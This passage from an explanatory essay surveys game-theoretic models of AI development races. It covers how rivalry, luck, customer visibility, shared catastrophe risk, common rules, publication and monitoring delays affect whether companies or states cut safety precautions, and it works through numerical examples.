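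Their other surprising result is that safety research can make a catastrophe more likely. In one example, e is 0.3, one state is ahead, and deploying the most powerful available system carries a 21 percent risk of catastrophe. Both states find this too dangerous and wait. If the laggard catches up, both deploy weaker and safer versions. The probability that the race ends in a catastrophe is about 4 percent. If safety research reduces the 21 percent risk to 16 percent, both states deploy their most powerful systems at once, and the overall probability rises to about 17 percent.

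This is like a driver going faster after fitting better brakes. Both percentages assume that the two states settle on the least dangerous equilibrium. Safety research is less likely to backfire when enmity is high, because the states would deploy their most powerful systems anyway. It also stops backfiring once it has made those systems safe enough. Partial safety improvements are therefore a concern when developers are still holding back, but the result gives little reason to withhold safety research from developers that are already racing at full speed.

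### Short races and long ones

Developers may copy whatever has worked for others instead of calculating an equilibrium. *To regulate or not*, by Han and co-authors, models this with a population of developers that race in pairs, each following a fixed strategy. Developers tend to switch to strategies that have earned more, so successful strategies spread.

A safe developer needs a certain number of rounds to finish, and an unsafe one finishes k times faster. In each round along the way, the two divide a smaller income from sales. An unsafe developer also has a probability p of a setback that wipes out everything it has earned.

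In a short race the final prize is nearly all that matters. With a prize of 10,000 and 100 rounds, it is worth 100 a round, compared with 4 a round from sales. Two safe developers finish together and split the prize. Two unsafe developers also split it, but they earn it k times faster and keep it with probability 1 − p. Both do better by being safe if 1 > k(1 − p), or

p > 1 − 1/k

Safe development spreads only under a stricter condition. Against a safe rival, a safe developer gets half the prize, and against an unsafe rival it gets nothing. An unsafe developer gets the whole prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one. That is three times as much in total, earned k times faster and kept with probability 1 − p. So safe development spreads if 1 > 3k(1 − p), or

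p > 1 − 1/(3k)

When unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, the outcome depends on the risk of a setback. If the risk is between 33 and 78 percent, unsafe development takes over, although everyone would earn more by being safe. Above 78 percent, safe development spreads without regulation. Below 33 percent, unsafe development spreads and gives developers a higher average payoff, so Han and co-authors warn that safety rules could reduce welfare at this level of risk.

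That warning depends on the model's measure of welfare, the developers' average payoff per round, which leaves out customers and everyone else. Measuring payoffs per round also makes speed very valuable. An unsafe pair finishes a ten-year race about 3.3 years early, which makes the prize worth 50 percent more in the model. With an ordinary discount rate of 3 percent a year, finishing early would make the prize worth only about 10 percent more, and the threshold for safe development to be better for both developers would fall from 33 percent to about 9 percent. The setback in the main model also hurts only the developer that causes it. The short-race thresholds stay the same if both developers share the setback, but the calculation leaves out harm to the rest of the world.

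In a long race, income along the way matters more than the final prize. If the race takes a million rounds, the same prize of 10,000 adds only 0.01 a round. *To regulate or not* assumes that an unsafe developer who is found out sells nothing in that round and a safe rival takes the whole market, so unsafe developers in a long race have to worry about exposure.

Suppose sales are worth 4 a round, precautions cost 1, and an unsafe developer has an even chance of exposure in each round. These are the average earnings per round before any setback:

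| | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| Safe developer | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Unsafe developer | 1.2 | 1.5 |

A safe developer does well against an unsafe one because it often has the market to itself. Its two payoffs add up to 2.8, compared with 2.7 for the unsafe developer, so safe development spreads even with no risk of a setback. Han and co-authors point out that safe development can spread too far. If the risk of a setback is below a third, two unsafe developers earn more on average than two safe ones, and they recommend encouraging risk-taking. This comparison counts only the developers' earnings, so it does not justify accepting a risk to other people.

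More competitors make the short race worse because one unsafe developer is enough to beat all the safe ones, and a larger group is more likely to include one. Unsafe development therefore prevails across a wider range of risks even though it is against everyone's interest, and the range in which safe development spreads without regulation disappears.

Who competes with whom also matters. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) simulated the same race on different networks of competitors. When each developer competed with four neighbours on a grid, the results hardly changed. When a few developers had many competitors and most had few, unsafe development became much less common in both short and long races. Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest that a regulator could influence a whole industry through a few well-connected companies.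 But their networks had at least 100 members, while frontier AI has only a handful of leading companies, most of which compete directly with one another. Frontier AI is therefore probably closer to the original model, where everyone is equally connected.

### When customers reward safety

The long race suggests that competition can encourage caution if customers learn which products are unsafe in time to buy from someone else. A small change to the model of Armstrong and colleagues shows how strong this effect has to be. Suppose customers can see how safe each developer is, and their business lets a developer recover a share v of the speed it loses by taking precautions. The leader's safety is then its lead divided by e × (1 − v).

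With a lead of 0.2 and e = 1, safety is 0.2 if customers cannot see it. It doubles to 0.4 if visible safety makes up for half of the speed lost to it, and reaches 1 if it makes up for 80 percent. If safety more than made up for the lost speed, even equally matched developers would compete to be the safest.

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a market in which competition raises spending on safety. One company provides a language model to several firms that compete for the same customers. In Tsoy's example, the firms are travel agencies that use a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency suffers the damage to its reputation or pays the fine.

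The provider first decides how much safety training to do, then bargains with each firm over the fee. Each firm can add its own safety training before deciding how much to sell. Each extra unit of training reduces the cost of accidents by less than the one before, so a firm adds training until the last unit costs as much as it saves.

A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its competitors. It benefits from this but ignores its competitors' loss, so competing firms do more safety training than would maximise the industry's total profits. In the race models, developers gain at their rivals' expense through speed instead of safety.

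Suppose doubling the safety training halves the cost of accidents, and the firms' products are moderately close substitutes (0.5 on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical). With two firms, Tsoy's formulas imply that each firm's product gets about 15 percent more safety training than would maximise their joint profit. With five firms, it gets about 53 percent more.

Adding competitors doesn't always make products safer. In the same example, each product has about 17 percent less safety training behind it when there are five firms than when there are two. Each firm sells less and earns less in a crowded market, so it has less to gain from reducing accidents. The finding that favours competition compares competing firms with the same firms acting together.

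The provider has less incentive to invest in safety than the firms do. In the main model, it bears none of the accident costs and benefits from safety only because it can charge more for a safer AI model. Bargaining leaves part of that gain with the firms, so the provider may invest less than would be best for the industry. This shortfall matters because the provider's safety training reaches every firm. A minimum safety standard raises investment in the model, but a very strict one could make the provider leave the market.

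Tsoy covers errors such as toxic replies, unqualified advice and help with misconduct, which developers can reduce by collecting more training data. The analysis explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. It also includes only one frontier developer, whose customers compete with each other, so there is no race between frontier developers. The analysis is good theoretical evidence that companies may want a reliable chatbot without being told to, but it doesn't contradict Armstrong and colleagues.

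Making a developer bear the harm it causes is also not enough to ensure caution. Stafford and colleagues tested a version of their model in which a disaster hurts only the state that deploys the technology. The states still took more risk than they would have without competition, because each still wanted to win. The researchers mention the US military's rapid change from biplanes to jets around the Second World War, when more than 15,000 people died in aviation accidents on American soil. Harm to the developer encourages caution only if it outweighs the prize. This is more likely in a market with no finish line, where a careless company gains a little more income this month and may lose its customers the next.

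### What competition rewards

In all the models, competition rewards speed when finishing first is worth much more than finishing second and cutting precautions gives a developer a real chance of winning. The pressure to cut precautions is greatest when luck matters little and the rivals are close, or when a rival is behind but could still win by cutting corners. It is also greater if a developer can win the prize before anyone discovers its methods.

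Competition rewards caution when a developer's income depends on keeping customers over a long period and customers can tell which products are unsafe. The developer responsible for a failure must also bear most of the resulting loss, and that loss must be larger than what it gained by hurrying. Low enmity between developers and a larger role for luck do not reward caution, but they reduce the disadvantage of being cautious. When enmity is low, a developer loses less by letting a rival go ahead, and when luck matters more, caution reduces its chance of winning by less.

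One company can face both sets of conditions at once. Its chatbot's everyday mistakes soon become public, and customers can move to a competitor. The same company may be racing to build a far more capable system whose worst failure would happen only once. Askell and colleagues doubted that buyers could judge the safety of a complex model, and buyers could hardly learn about a catastrophic failure by experiencing it. A good record on everyday errors is therefore weak evidence of how much catastrophic risk a company will take to finish first. Competition would reward caution about that risk only if customers, investors or regulators recognised the danger before launch, for example through tests they trusted, and withheld enough money or permission that hurrying left the company worse off.

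## Why companies race when they would share the catastrophe

Even a selfish company has some reason to be careful, because a catastrophe it caused would ruin it along with everyone else. But this reason is weakened by the fact that its rivals might cause a catastrophe even if it holds back.

Suppose a rival will build a dangerous AI whatever anyone else does. There is a 30 percent chance of a catastrophe, in which each company loses 10. Otherwise, the winner gains 4. A company that stays out cannot win, so its expected payoff is 0.3 × (−10) = −3. If it joins, has an even chance of winning and adds no danger, its expected payoff is −3 + 0.7 × 0.5 × 4 = −1.6. It does better by joining, although both companies now expect to lose 1.6 and both would have had 0 if nobody had built anything.

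The company's choice changes if joining makes a catastrophe sufficiently more likely. At a catastrophe probability of p, a company that joins expects 2(1 − p) − 10p, or 2 − 12p. This falls below −3 when p passes 5/12, about 42 percent. The company would therefore add almost 12 percentage points of danger for an even chance at the prize. It would add less if the catastrophe cost more:

| Cost of catastrophe | Payoff from staying out | Payoff from joining, no added danger | Most danger it would add |
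|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −3 | −1.6 | 11.7 points |
| 100 | −30 | −28.6 | 1.4 points |
| 1,000 | −300 | −298.6 | 0.14 points |

If joining adds no danger, it is better by 1.4 in every row. The size of the shared loss affects the company's choice only through the danger the company itself would add.

The company also ignores part of that danger. Suppose joining raises the probability from 30 to 35 percent. The company joins because it then expects −2.2 instead of −3. Its rival expected −0.2 when it was racing alone and now also expects −2.2, a loss of 2. Of that loss, 1.3 is expected prize money that passes to the company that joined. The other 0.7 is the rival's share of the added danger, which is an externality. If a hundred other people or companies would each lose 10 in a catastrophe, the added danger raises their expected losses by 50 in total, but the company's calculation stays the same.

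### Whether the shared loss cancels out

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that a shared catastrophe does not deter racing at all, however bad it is. In the model, two countries can each deploy AGI. The first to do so pays a cost I and, if the AI is safe, wins a prize V. In the simplest version the other country gets nothing. A catastrophe has probability p and costs each country D. The expected payoffs are:

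Deploying first: (1 − p)V − pD − I

Letting the rival deploy first: −pD

The term pD appears in both lines, so it cancels. Deploying first is better whenever (1 − p)V is greater than I, however large D is.

Suppose p is 0.3, I is 1 and D is 10. Each country prefers to deploy first if the prize is above 1.4. Without a rival, it would deploy only if the prize were above 5.7, where it would expect to gain. Between these values, in what Tan calls the "suicide region", both countries are willing to deploy at an expected loss. Doubling D to 20 raises the upper limit to 10 and leaves the lower limit at 1.4, so a worse catastrophe widens the range. Rendall and colleagues likewise think that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative was to fall behind a rival.

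Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A country that doesn't strike first can expect peace to continue as long as its enemy is also deterred. Waiting is then worth about 0 instead of −pD, and a more destructive war makes striking first less attractive.

The algebra is correct, but the cancellation depends on using the same p in both lines. This assumes that a country that holds back does not change the danger, because its rival deploys an equally dangerous system at the same moment. Tan accepts this, saying that waiting has no effect on the likelihood of catastrophe. But elsewhere in the model, AI becomes safer the longer developers work on safety before deploying it.

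A large enough catastrophe does deter racing if waiting makes deployment safer. Suppose that holding back delays a country's deployment by a year, and the extra safety work lowers the probability of catastrophe from 30 to 22 percent. With a prize of 4 and a cost of 1, deploying first is worth 1.8 before counting the catastrophe. Waiting reduces the expected harm by 0.08 × D, where D is the harm a catastrophe would do to the country. If D is above 22.5, the country does better to hold back, even though its rival is then certain to take the whole prize.

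Racing can also add danger if the loser's AI could cause a catastrophe as well as the winner's. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* raises this possibility in the discussion below the essay. If each project has an independent 30 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the total probability rises from 30 percent with one project to 51 percent with two. That is above the 42 percent limit in the opening example, so the second company stays out. With a 30 percent risk from its own project, it would stay out even without a rival, since building alone would give it a payoff of −0.2.

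A developer that thinks it is safer than its rival has an incentive to race. If it believes that its own AI is 5 percentage points less likely to cause a catastrophe, deploying first is worth an additional 0.05 × D, where D is the developer's loss from a catastrophe. Tan calls this the "saviour premium", and it gives the developers who fear a catastrophe most the most reason to hurry. If both rivals race for this reason, at least one is mistaken, because they cannot both be the safer one.

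Tan's argument is strongest when two equally careful rivals are both ready to deploy and only the first can win. It applies less to the earlier years of research, when a slower pace gives developers more time for safety work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing also makes an opponent more likely to race, which increases the danger from that opponent. In the RAND model by Abraham and colleagues, a large shared loss can make mutual restraint stable. Tan's model gives a different result, which Tan attributes to timing. The RAND model covers the choice of whether to start racing, while in Tan's model the rival is already racing at full speed.

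A penalty that falls only on the developer that deploys gives it a reason to wait, because it would avoid the penalty if its rival deployed instead. Tan finds that in a winner-take-all race, a penalty of 2D for unsafe deployment would make the developer as cautious as a planner who counted both countries' losses. The developer would have to post the money in advance, because nobody could collect it after a catastrophe. Tan acknowledges that no company or state could post that much, but even a smaller penalty would discourage early deployment. The alternative is to share the prize. In the example with D at 10, the country that comes second would need about 43 percent of it.

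### More companies and more resources

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that each divide limited resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed raises a company's chance of reaching AGI first, while spending on safety makes a catastrophe less likely but delays AGI.

Splitting a fixed pool of resources among more companies shifts some of those resources from safety to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe. One reason for this shift may be that a company's safety work protects it from its own AI but not from a rival's. A company with one rival may well reach AGI first, so its own precautions are likely to matter, but a company with nine rivals probably won't be first, so its survival depends mostly on their precautions.

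The model also has a critical market size. Below it, companies can expect to gain from achieving AGI, but above it they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda explains why in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita work. A catastrophe would affect companies whether or not they took part, so they "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

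Giving every company more resources always brings AGI sooner in this model, but it can make AGI either safer or more dangerous. It can improve safety when there are few competitors, because they can do more safety work while also developing AGI faster. Above the critical market size, more resources raise the risk.

A likely explanation is how companies value time. When AGI is worth having, companies want it soon. More resources bring it closer anyway, so they lose less by using some of them for safety. When AGI has a negative expected value, companies gain from every year that it doesn't arrive, so they have some reason to hold back. But better-funded rivals will bring it soon regardless, so one company's restraint delays it less. A limit on computing power could therefore make a crowded race safer and a race between two companies more dangerous.

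Bueno de Mesquita thinks this may also explain why some AI companies call for regulation while investing heavily in development, since common rules would slow their rivals too.

### How much of the hurry comes from the prize

Gan models how fast three companies would develop AI with and without a common rule. The modeled period begins when AI can do the work of machine-learning engineers and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses how much of its compute to spend on making AI more capable, and safety research always gets 5 percent. Installed compute doubles every six months. AI also speeds up research, so by the end the same compute produces results ten times as fast. At full speed the period lasts 18 months, and half of the progress comes in the last three.

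State risk and step risk contribute equally to the danger at full speed. In Gan's main case, a year of safety research cuts both by about 64 percent at each later stage of development. Gan defines the value of a month as the reduction in total hazard, H, from one more month of delay, after allowing for the longer exposure. At full speed it is 8.3 percent, meaning that a month's delay by all three companies would lower H by 0.083, from 1.39 to about 1.31.

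A company is reluctant to accept that delay for three reasons. The first is that it discounts future payoffs. At a rate of 3 percent a year, each month of delay reduces its expected payoff by 0.25 percent.

Companies also race to win the prize. In the main case, the prize is half of the industry's total value, and a year's head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by 2.5. Falling behind by a month then reduces the company's expected payoff by about 2.5 percent, which brings the total loss from the delay to 2.75 percent.

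If only one company delays, only its own third of the total hazard falls, so it gets a third of the safety that a delay by all three would bring. Its rivals are safer too, but it has no selfish reason to count that. Because of this externality, the value of a month must be three times 2.75 percent, or about 8.3 percent, before the company will slow down. Under a common rule, all three delay together and none falls behind, so a value above 0.25 percent is enough.

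| | Required value of a month | Compute spent on capability | Length of the period | Catastrophe probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing without the externality | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Racing without the contest | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The 37 months come from Gan's formula for arrival dates. In this model, the common rule is far better even for the companies themselves, because each company's expected payoff is about 3.3 times as high as in the race. Discounting over the extra 51 months reduces the payoff by about 12 percent, but the companies' chance of surviving to collect it rises from 25 to 94 percent.

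The common rule almost stops capability research, leaving it 0.06 percent of compute. Companies can still finish in under six years because their compute keeps doubling. After 69 months, each has nearly 2,900 times as much as it started with. If chip production grew more slowly, companies would take much longer to finish under such a rule.

The share of the danger that comes from the contest depends on which force Gan removes first. Removing the contest first lowers the catastrophe probability from 75 to 12 percent, which is 63 of the 69 percentage points between racing and the common rule, or 91 percent. Removing the externality first lowers the probability to 33 percent, and the contest then accounts for only 27 points, or 39 percent. The two shares average 65 percent. The order matters because the externality triples every private gain from speed, including the gain from the contest, so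 the two forces together add far more danger than the sum of what each adds alone.

Gan assumes that racing companies put half their compute into capability research, then calculates how valuable a head start must be to make them do so. These percentages are therefore not evidence of what motivates real companies. The calculation does show that discounting and the externality can't explain racing at that speed by themselves. If they were the only forces, companies in the main case would slow down until the period lasted 55 months.

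Racing also doesn't require a winner-take-all contest. In the main case, a company a year ahead of two equally matched rivals has a 55 percent chance of the prize, compared with 33 percent if all three are level. Together with the other two forces, that advantage is enough to keep companies racing at full speed.

### When one company slows down

If one of Gan's companies adopts the common rule's 0.06 percent share by itself, its rivals respond by cutting their own share from 50 to 35 percent. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is about 27 percent of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound everyone. Most of the fall comes from the company's own restraint, since the probability would have fallen to about 61 percent even if its rivals had stayed at 50 percent.

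The company's safety efforts mostly benefit others. By Gan's formulas, they cut its chance of winning the prize from a third to about 1 percent. Even counting its better chance of survival, its expected payoff falls by about a fifth, while each rival's payoff more than doubles.

If the company cuts its research share less drastically, to 5 percent, the probability of catastrophe falls to 65 percent and the company's own expected payoff falls by only about 3 percent. A company in this model could therefore make everyone noticeably safer at little loss to itself, although a common rule would have a much larger effect. The loss would be larger if a head start mattered more than Gan assumes, and it might be smaller for a company that is already ahead. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* describes a pattern in which the leader pauses until the follower, which keeps racing, catches up or safety improves.

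If one company slows down slightly, its rivals may not slow down at all. Their response depends on how large the prize is compared with what each company would be worth without it. With three companies, rivals slow down if the prize is more than three times that value and speed up if it is less. Gan's main case is exactly at this boundary, so rivals hardly react. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors are more optimistic. In their model, if a company convincingly commits to more safety work, its competitors should slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. The commitment has to be convincing because each company would prefer that only its rivals slowed down.

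Requiring more safety work also helps less if speed isn't limited. If every company had to spend 25 percent of its compute on safety instead of 5 percent, racing companies would raise their capability research from 50 to 75 percent by taking compute away from serving customers. The probability of catastrophe would fall to 54 percent, compared with 4.1 percent if there were also a common rule on speed. Gan therefore expects the White House accord of September 2026, which covers safety controls but not speed, to leave companies with the same incentive to race.

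### Publishing every discovery

In Gan's model, if all companies published their capability discoveries immediately, they would slow to the pace of the common rule even without a limit on speed. No company could get ahead, so none would have a reason to hurry for the prize.

Publication would also remove the externality. In an ordinary race, a company that does enough extra research to finish a month sooner gets the whole month for itself but bears only a third of the hazard that would result if all three companies did the same. If all discoveries are public, its extra research moves all three forward by about a third of a month. The company then gets a third of the benefit and a third of the hazard, the same ratio all three would face if they decided together. Since very little capability research is best for the group, the company would also choose to do very little.

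This result is about sharing discoveries, not knowing how capable a rival is. In the race Armstrong and colleagues studied, developers usually took more risks when they learned about each other's capabilities, because they still couldn't use each other's work. Monitoring how much compute a company uses for safety also wouldn't have the same effect as publishing discoveries.

Gan gives three reasons why publication would do less in practice than in the model. A company that delays publication keeps its head start until it publishes, and a company that keeps some of its research private can use it to get ahead. Foreign rivals, which the model leaves out, can also use whatever is published.

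Each company would have a strong incentive to cheat, because if it hid an important discovery while the others published, it would have both its own discovery and all of theirs. Publication could also let new developers reach the frontier, a possibility the model leaves out by fixing the number of companies. The new developers might be less careful than the original three, and other people could use the published discoveries to cause deliberate harm. The result is therefore more useful for understanding why companies race than as an argument for publishing everything.

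### What depends on the assumptions

Gan takes several main inputs from a worked example in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, including the three companies, the 18 months at full speed and the 75 percent probability of catastrophe. The example puts that probability at 40 percent if the government caps the risk that companies may take, and Gan uses this figure to set how much safety research achieves. These inputs are forecasters' judgments, not measurements. Gan adds assumptions about the growth of compute, the size of the prize and when the danger occurs. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and to write the simulation code, and reports checking all of Claude's output.

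Changing one input at a time gives these catastrophe probabilities:

| Changed assumption | Racing | Common rule |
|---|---|---|
| None (main case) | 75% | 6% |
| Two companies | 53% | 6% |
| Four companies | 81% | 6% |
| A head start matters half as much | 49% | 6% |
| A head start matters twice as much | 81% | 6% |
| The full-speed period lasts 36 months | 75% | 4% |
| Full-speed danger is 25% | 25% | 4% |

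Racing is considerably more dangerous than the common rule in every row. For the last two rows, Gan recalculates the value of a head start so that companies still put half of their compute into capability research. In the rows for two and four companies, the total hazard at any given speed doesn't depend on the number of companies. If each additional company added its own hazard instead, each might race less hard, but the total risk would still rise with every company added in the cases Gan tested, from one to five companies.

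The contest's importance is less certain. If full-speed development has a 25 percent probability of catastrophe instead of 75 percent, removing the contest first closes 69 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule, but removing it after the externality closes only 20 percent. The average is 44 percent, so the externality then accounts for slightly more of the gap than the contest does. If the probability is below about 12 percent, discounting and the externality are enough, even without the contest, to make companies put more than half of their compute into capability research.

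Gan's method also fails when the full-speed period is shorter than about 13 months, because no value of a head start then makes companies settle on half of their compute. If a head start is worth the same as in the main case, they race even harder and spend all their compute on capability research except the 5 percent for safety.

In the model, each company chooses one research share and keeps it for the whole period. A real company could race through the safer early stages and slow down near the end, when most of the danger occurs, or speed up if it learned that a rival had pulled ahead. The model also leaves out income from customers during the period, which could push companies toward either speed or safety.

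The case for slowing down depends most on whether safety research produces useful knowledge. If it didn't, the companies in Gan's model would have no reason to slow down, even under a common rule.

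## When rivals can slow down together

The companies in Gan's model can't change speed partway through, but real companies can watch each other and adjust their speed. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

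Hassabis's answer describes a stag hunt, where companies that trust each other will hold back. Amodei's preference would also fit a prisoner's dilemma, where trust alone is not enough. Companies can make such statements without giving anything up, so the statements can't show which game they are in. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange and ask why coordination is hard.

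### When a company stops advancing

In the model, two companies improve their technology at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. A company's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. Development can cause a catastrophe that ends both companies' profits. The risk of catastrophe depends only on the frontier, meaning the leading company's technology, and it disappears once both companies have stopped.

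Suppose another year of development would permanently raise a company's profits by 20 percent, and the hazard is 12 percent a year. By continuing for a moment, the company adds to its future profits at a rate of 20 percent a year and risks losing them all at 12 percent a year. It therefore continues, and would stop only if the hazard rose above 20 percent. The size of the profits and the discount rate don't matter, because the gain and the loss are both shares of the same future profits.

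The gain from advancing depends on where the rival is. Suppose each year of development makes a company's product 5 percent more valuable, and a year's lead raises its market share from 50 to 57 percent. For two companies that are level, the extra share is worth about 15 percent a year, so the total gain is 20 percent. A company far ahead already has most of the market and gains less. If the hazard starts at 1 percent a year and doubles annually, Fudenberg and Koh's formulas give these results:

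| Stopping point | Years of development | Hazard at that point | Catastrophe probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for both companies together | 2.3 | 5% | 6% |
| One company advances and its rival never starts | 3.6 | 13% | 15% |
| Two level companies, each expecting the other to stop | 4.3 | 20% | 24% |

The last two rows are the model's lower and upper bounds on how far the frontier advances. If each company sees immediately when the other stops, the frontier reaches at least the lower bound and never passes the upper one in any equilibrium.

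The upper bound holds because once the hazard passes 20 percent, a company would rather stop than pull ahead of a rival whose technology stayed frozen. If one company stops, the other sees this and stops too, so neither has to fear being left behind. The lower bound holds because a rival's progress never reduces the proportional gain from a company's own progress. The last company still developing therefore has at least as much reason to continue as it would if its rival had never started.

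Good information alone does not lead the companies to stop on the date that is best for them jointly. When both advance together, neither gains market share. Their only gain is the 5 percent improvement in their products, so they would like to stop together when the hazard reaches 5 percent. But either company could still gain by continuing at that point, so they would need something like Gan's common rule to make them stop.

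### Slow news and doubtful rivals

A company may not notice for some time that its rival has stopped. During the delay, the company that stopped loses ground, and the danger continues because its rival is still advancing. Long delays can therefore make it an equilibrium for the companies to race forever, which makes catastrophe certain in this model. With shorter delays the companies do stop, but each would like the other to stop first, so the frontier moves past the upper bound. On average, this overshoot shrinks roughly in proportion as the delay gets shorter.

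Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with a very dangerous technology. The hazard is 1 a year, which means a 63 percent chance of catastrophe within twelve months. A year of development raises a company's own profits by about 50 percent and lowers its rival's by about 25 percent. The discount rate is 10 percent. A company gets the equivalent of 10 years of current profits if both companies stop now, 1.2 years if both race forever, and 0.7 years if it stops but its rival never does.

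Because companies gain so much from stopping, those that trust each other can stop together even if news about their rivals takes a very long time to arrive. Racing forever is an equilibrium only if this delay averages more than 15 years, and even then stopping together is also an equilibrium.

Doubt about the rival does more damage. Suppose some companies never stop, whatever the danger, and trust is the probability that a rival is not one of them. Two companies that would be willing to stop can do so on a date both expect, or one can stop first and hope that the other follows. The trust they need depends on how quickly news travels:

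| Average delay in noticing a stop | Trust needed to stop together | Trust needed to stop first |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 7% | 30% |
| 1 year | 12% | 11% |
| 6 months | 18% | 8% |

If trust is too low for either method, every equilibrium is an endless race. With a four-year delay and trust between 7 and 30 percent, stopping together and racing forever are both equilibria, so the outcome depends on what each company expects the other to do. Above 30 percent, a company benefits from stopping first when its rival would probably keep racing otherwise, which makes an endless race less likely.

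Faster monitoring can first weaken restraint and then restore it. Suppose each company thinks there is a one in twelve chance that its rival is willing to stop. With a four-year monitoring delay, they can stop together. With a one-year delay, every equilibrium is a race. With a six-month delay, stopping first becomes worthwhile.

Faster news reduces what a company loses by cheating. A company that is supposed to stop on an agreed date can keep racing until it sees that its rival has stopped. If the rival does stop, waiting is worth 4.1 years of profits when the news takes four years to arrive and 6.9 when it takes one, compared with 10 for stopping on time. Waiting also protects the company from being the only one to stop. But if both companies wait, neither stops. Faster news also helps the company that stops first, because a willing rival follows sooner. In this example, that benefit is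 large enough to restore restraint only when the delay falls to about seven months.

The reversal happens only within a narrow range of trust, from about 7 to 12 percent in this example. The range is about 27 to 35 percent if the hazard is 0.3 a year, a company's own progress adds 20 percent to its profits, and its rival's progress takes away 15 percent. At higher levels of trust, faster news only helps. If trust is 50 percent and the delay is six months, the probability that two willing companies race forever is below 1 percent. Modest improvements in monitoring can therefore do harm when rivals deeply distrust each other, but the result is not a general argument against monitoring.

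These results assume that the danger ends when development stops. If a finished system remains dangerous, stopping only prevents the hazard from rising further, and Fudenberg and Koh find that a higher hazard can prolong the race. Suppose the discount rate is 5 percent and another year of development adds one percentage point to a permanent hazard. The extra year costs a company 10 percent of its future profits if the hazard is already 5 percent, but only 4 percent if it is already 20 percent. A company that would gain 6 percent from the extra year therefore stops at the lower hazard but continues at the higher one, where its expected future profits are already smaller.

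### Keeping pace with safety research

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a second paper by Fudenberg and Koh, models companies that can pause and resume AI development. Safety research advances at a fixed speed, slower than companies can develop AI. There is no danger while capabilities stay at or below the level that safety research can handle. Once capabilities exceed that level, the danger continues, even during a pause, until safety research catches up.

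Suppose safety research moves at half of full speed, and profits grow by 20 percent a year when both companies race. If both keep pace with safety research instead, profits grow by 10 percent a year without danger. Racing therefore adds 10 percentage points of growth and exposes the companies to the hazard. Both prefer joint pacing once the effective hazard exceeds 10 percent a year. (The effective hazard is the constant rate that would make racing from a safe start exactly as valuable as it is under the real, changing hazard.)

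Pacing is an equilibrium here because each company sees immediately when its rival speeds up and can start racing in response. The company that speeds up first therefore gains no lasting lead and ends up in a race that both companies like less than pacing. A shared preference for pacing would not be enough on its own, since both players in a prisoner's dilemma also prefer joint restraint.

But racing can remain an equilibrium too. Suppose the 20 percent growth from joint progress is a 30 percent gain from a company's own progress minus a 10 percent loss from its rival's. If its rival always races, a company that slows down loses ground and gets at most a short period of safety. Slowing down is then worthwhile only if the effective hazard is above 15 percent a year, half of the 30 percent gain. Above that level, a company with a lead would slow down for a while even against such a rival, so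 racing at all times is no longer an equilibrium.

The hazard therefore falls into three regions, whose limits depend on how fast safety research moves:

| Speed of safety research (full speed = 100%) | Only racing | Racing or pacing | Only pacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Below 18% a year | 18–27% | Above 27% |
| 50% | Below 10% | 10–15% | Above 15% |
| 80% | Below 4% | 4–6% | Above 6% |

The table compares strategies that depend only on the companies' current positions. It contains no prisoner's dilemma. In the left-hand region the companies race because they want to, and in the middle region they are in something like a stag hunt. Because they can see and respond to each other's moves, they can sustain pacing whenever they prefer it to racing.

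Companies may still prefer a choice that is bad for everyone else, because they count only lost profits. With safety research at half speed, two companies facing a 9 percent yearly hazard would both race. Jones's planner, who counts lives as well as consumption, refused a 2 percent hazard in return for 10 percent growth.

Starting late also makes pacing harder. If capabilities are already ahead of safety research, the companies have to wait for it to catch up, and the danger continues in the meantime. With a constant hazard of 12 percent and a discount rate of 25 percent, two level companies would accept a wait of up to seven months. If the wait were longer, they would race on. At a hazard of 20 percent they would accept up to two years. (The discount rate has to be this high because profits that grow by 20 percent a year would otherwise have infinite value.)

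### Hidden progress

An AI company usually has better systems internally than the ones it has released. In an extension of the model, a rival learns of a company's progress only when the new system is deployed, after a fixed lag. A company could then race in secret during the lag and keep the lead it gained, even if its rival raced from then on.

With the same profits and discount rate, and safety research at half speed, pacing survives the following lags:

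| Hazard per year | Longest lag at which pacing is an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| 10.5% | 8 months |
| 11% | 17 months |
| 12% | 3.2 years |
| 15% or more | Any |

Hidden progress therefore breaks pacing mainly when the companies only slightly prefer pacing to racing. It matters more if each company's progress cuts more from its rival's profits. Suppose a company's own progress adds 60 percent to its profits and its rival's takes away 40 percent, so that progress by both still adds 20 percent. At a 12 percent hazard, the longest lag at which pacing holds then falls from 3.2 years to eight months. With a longer lag, the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, because both would like to pace but each would gain by secretly speeding up.

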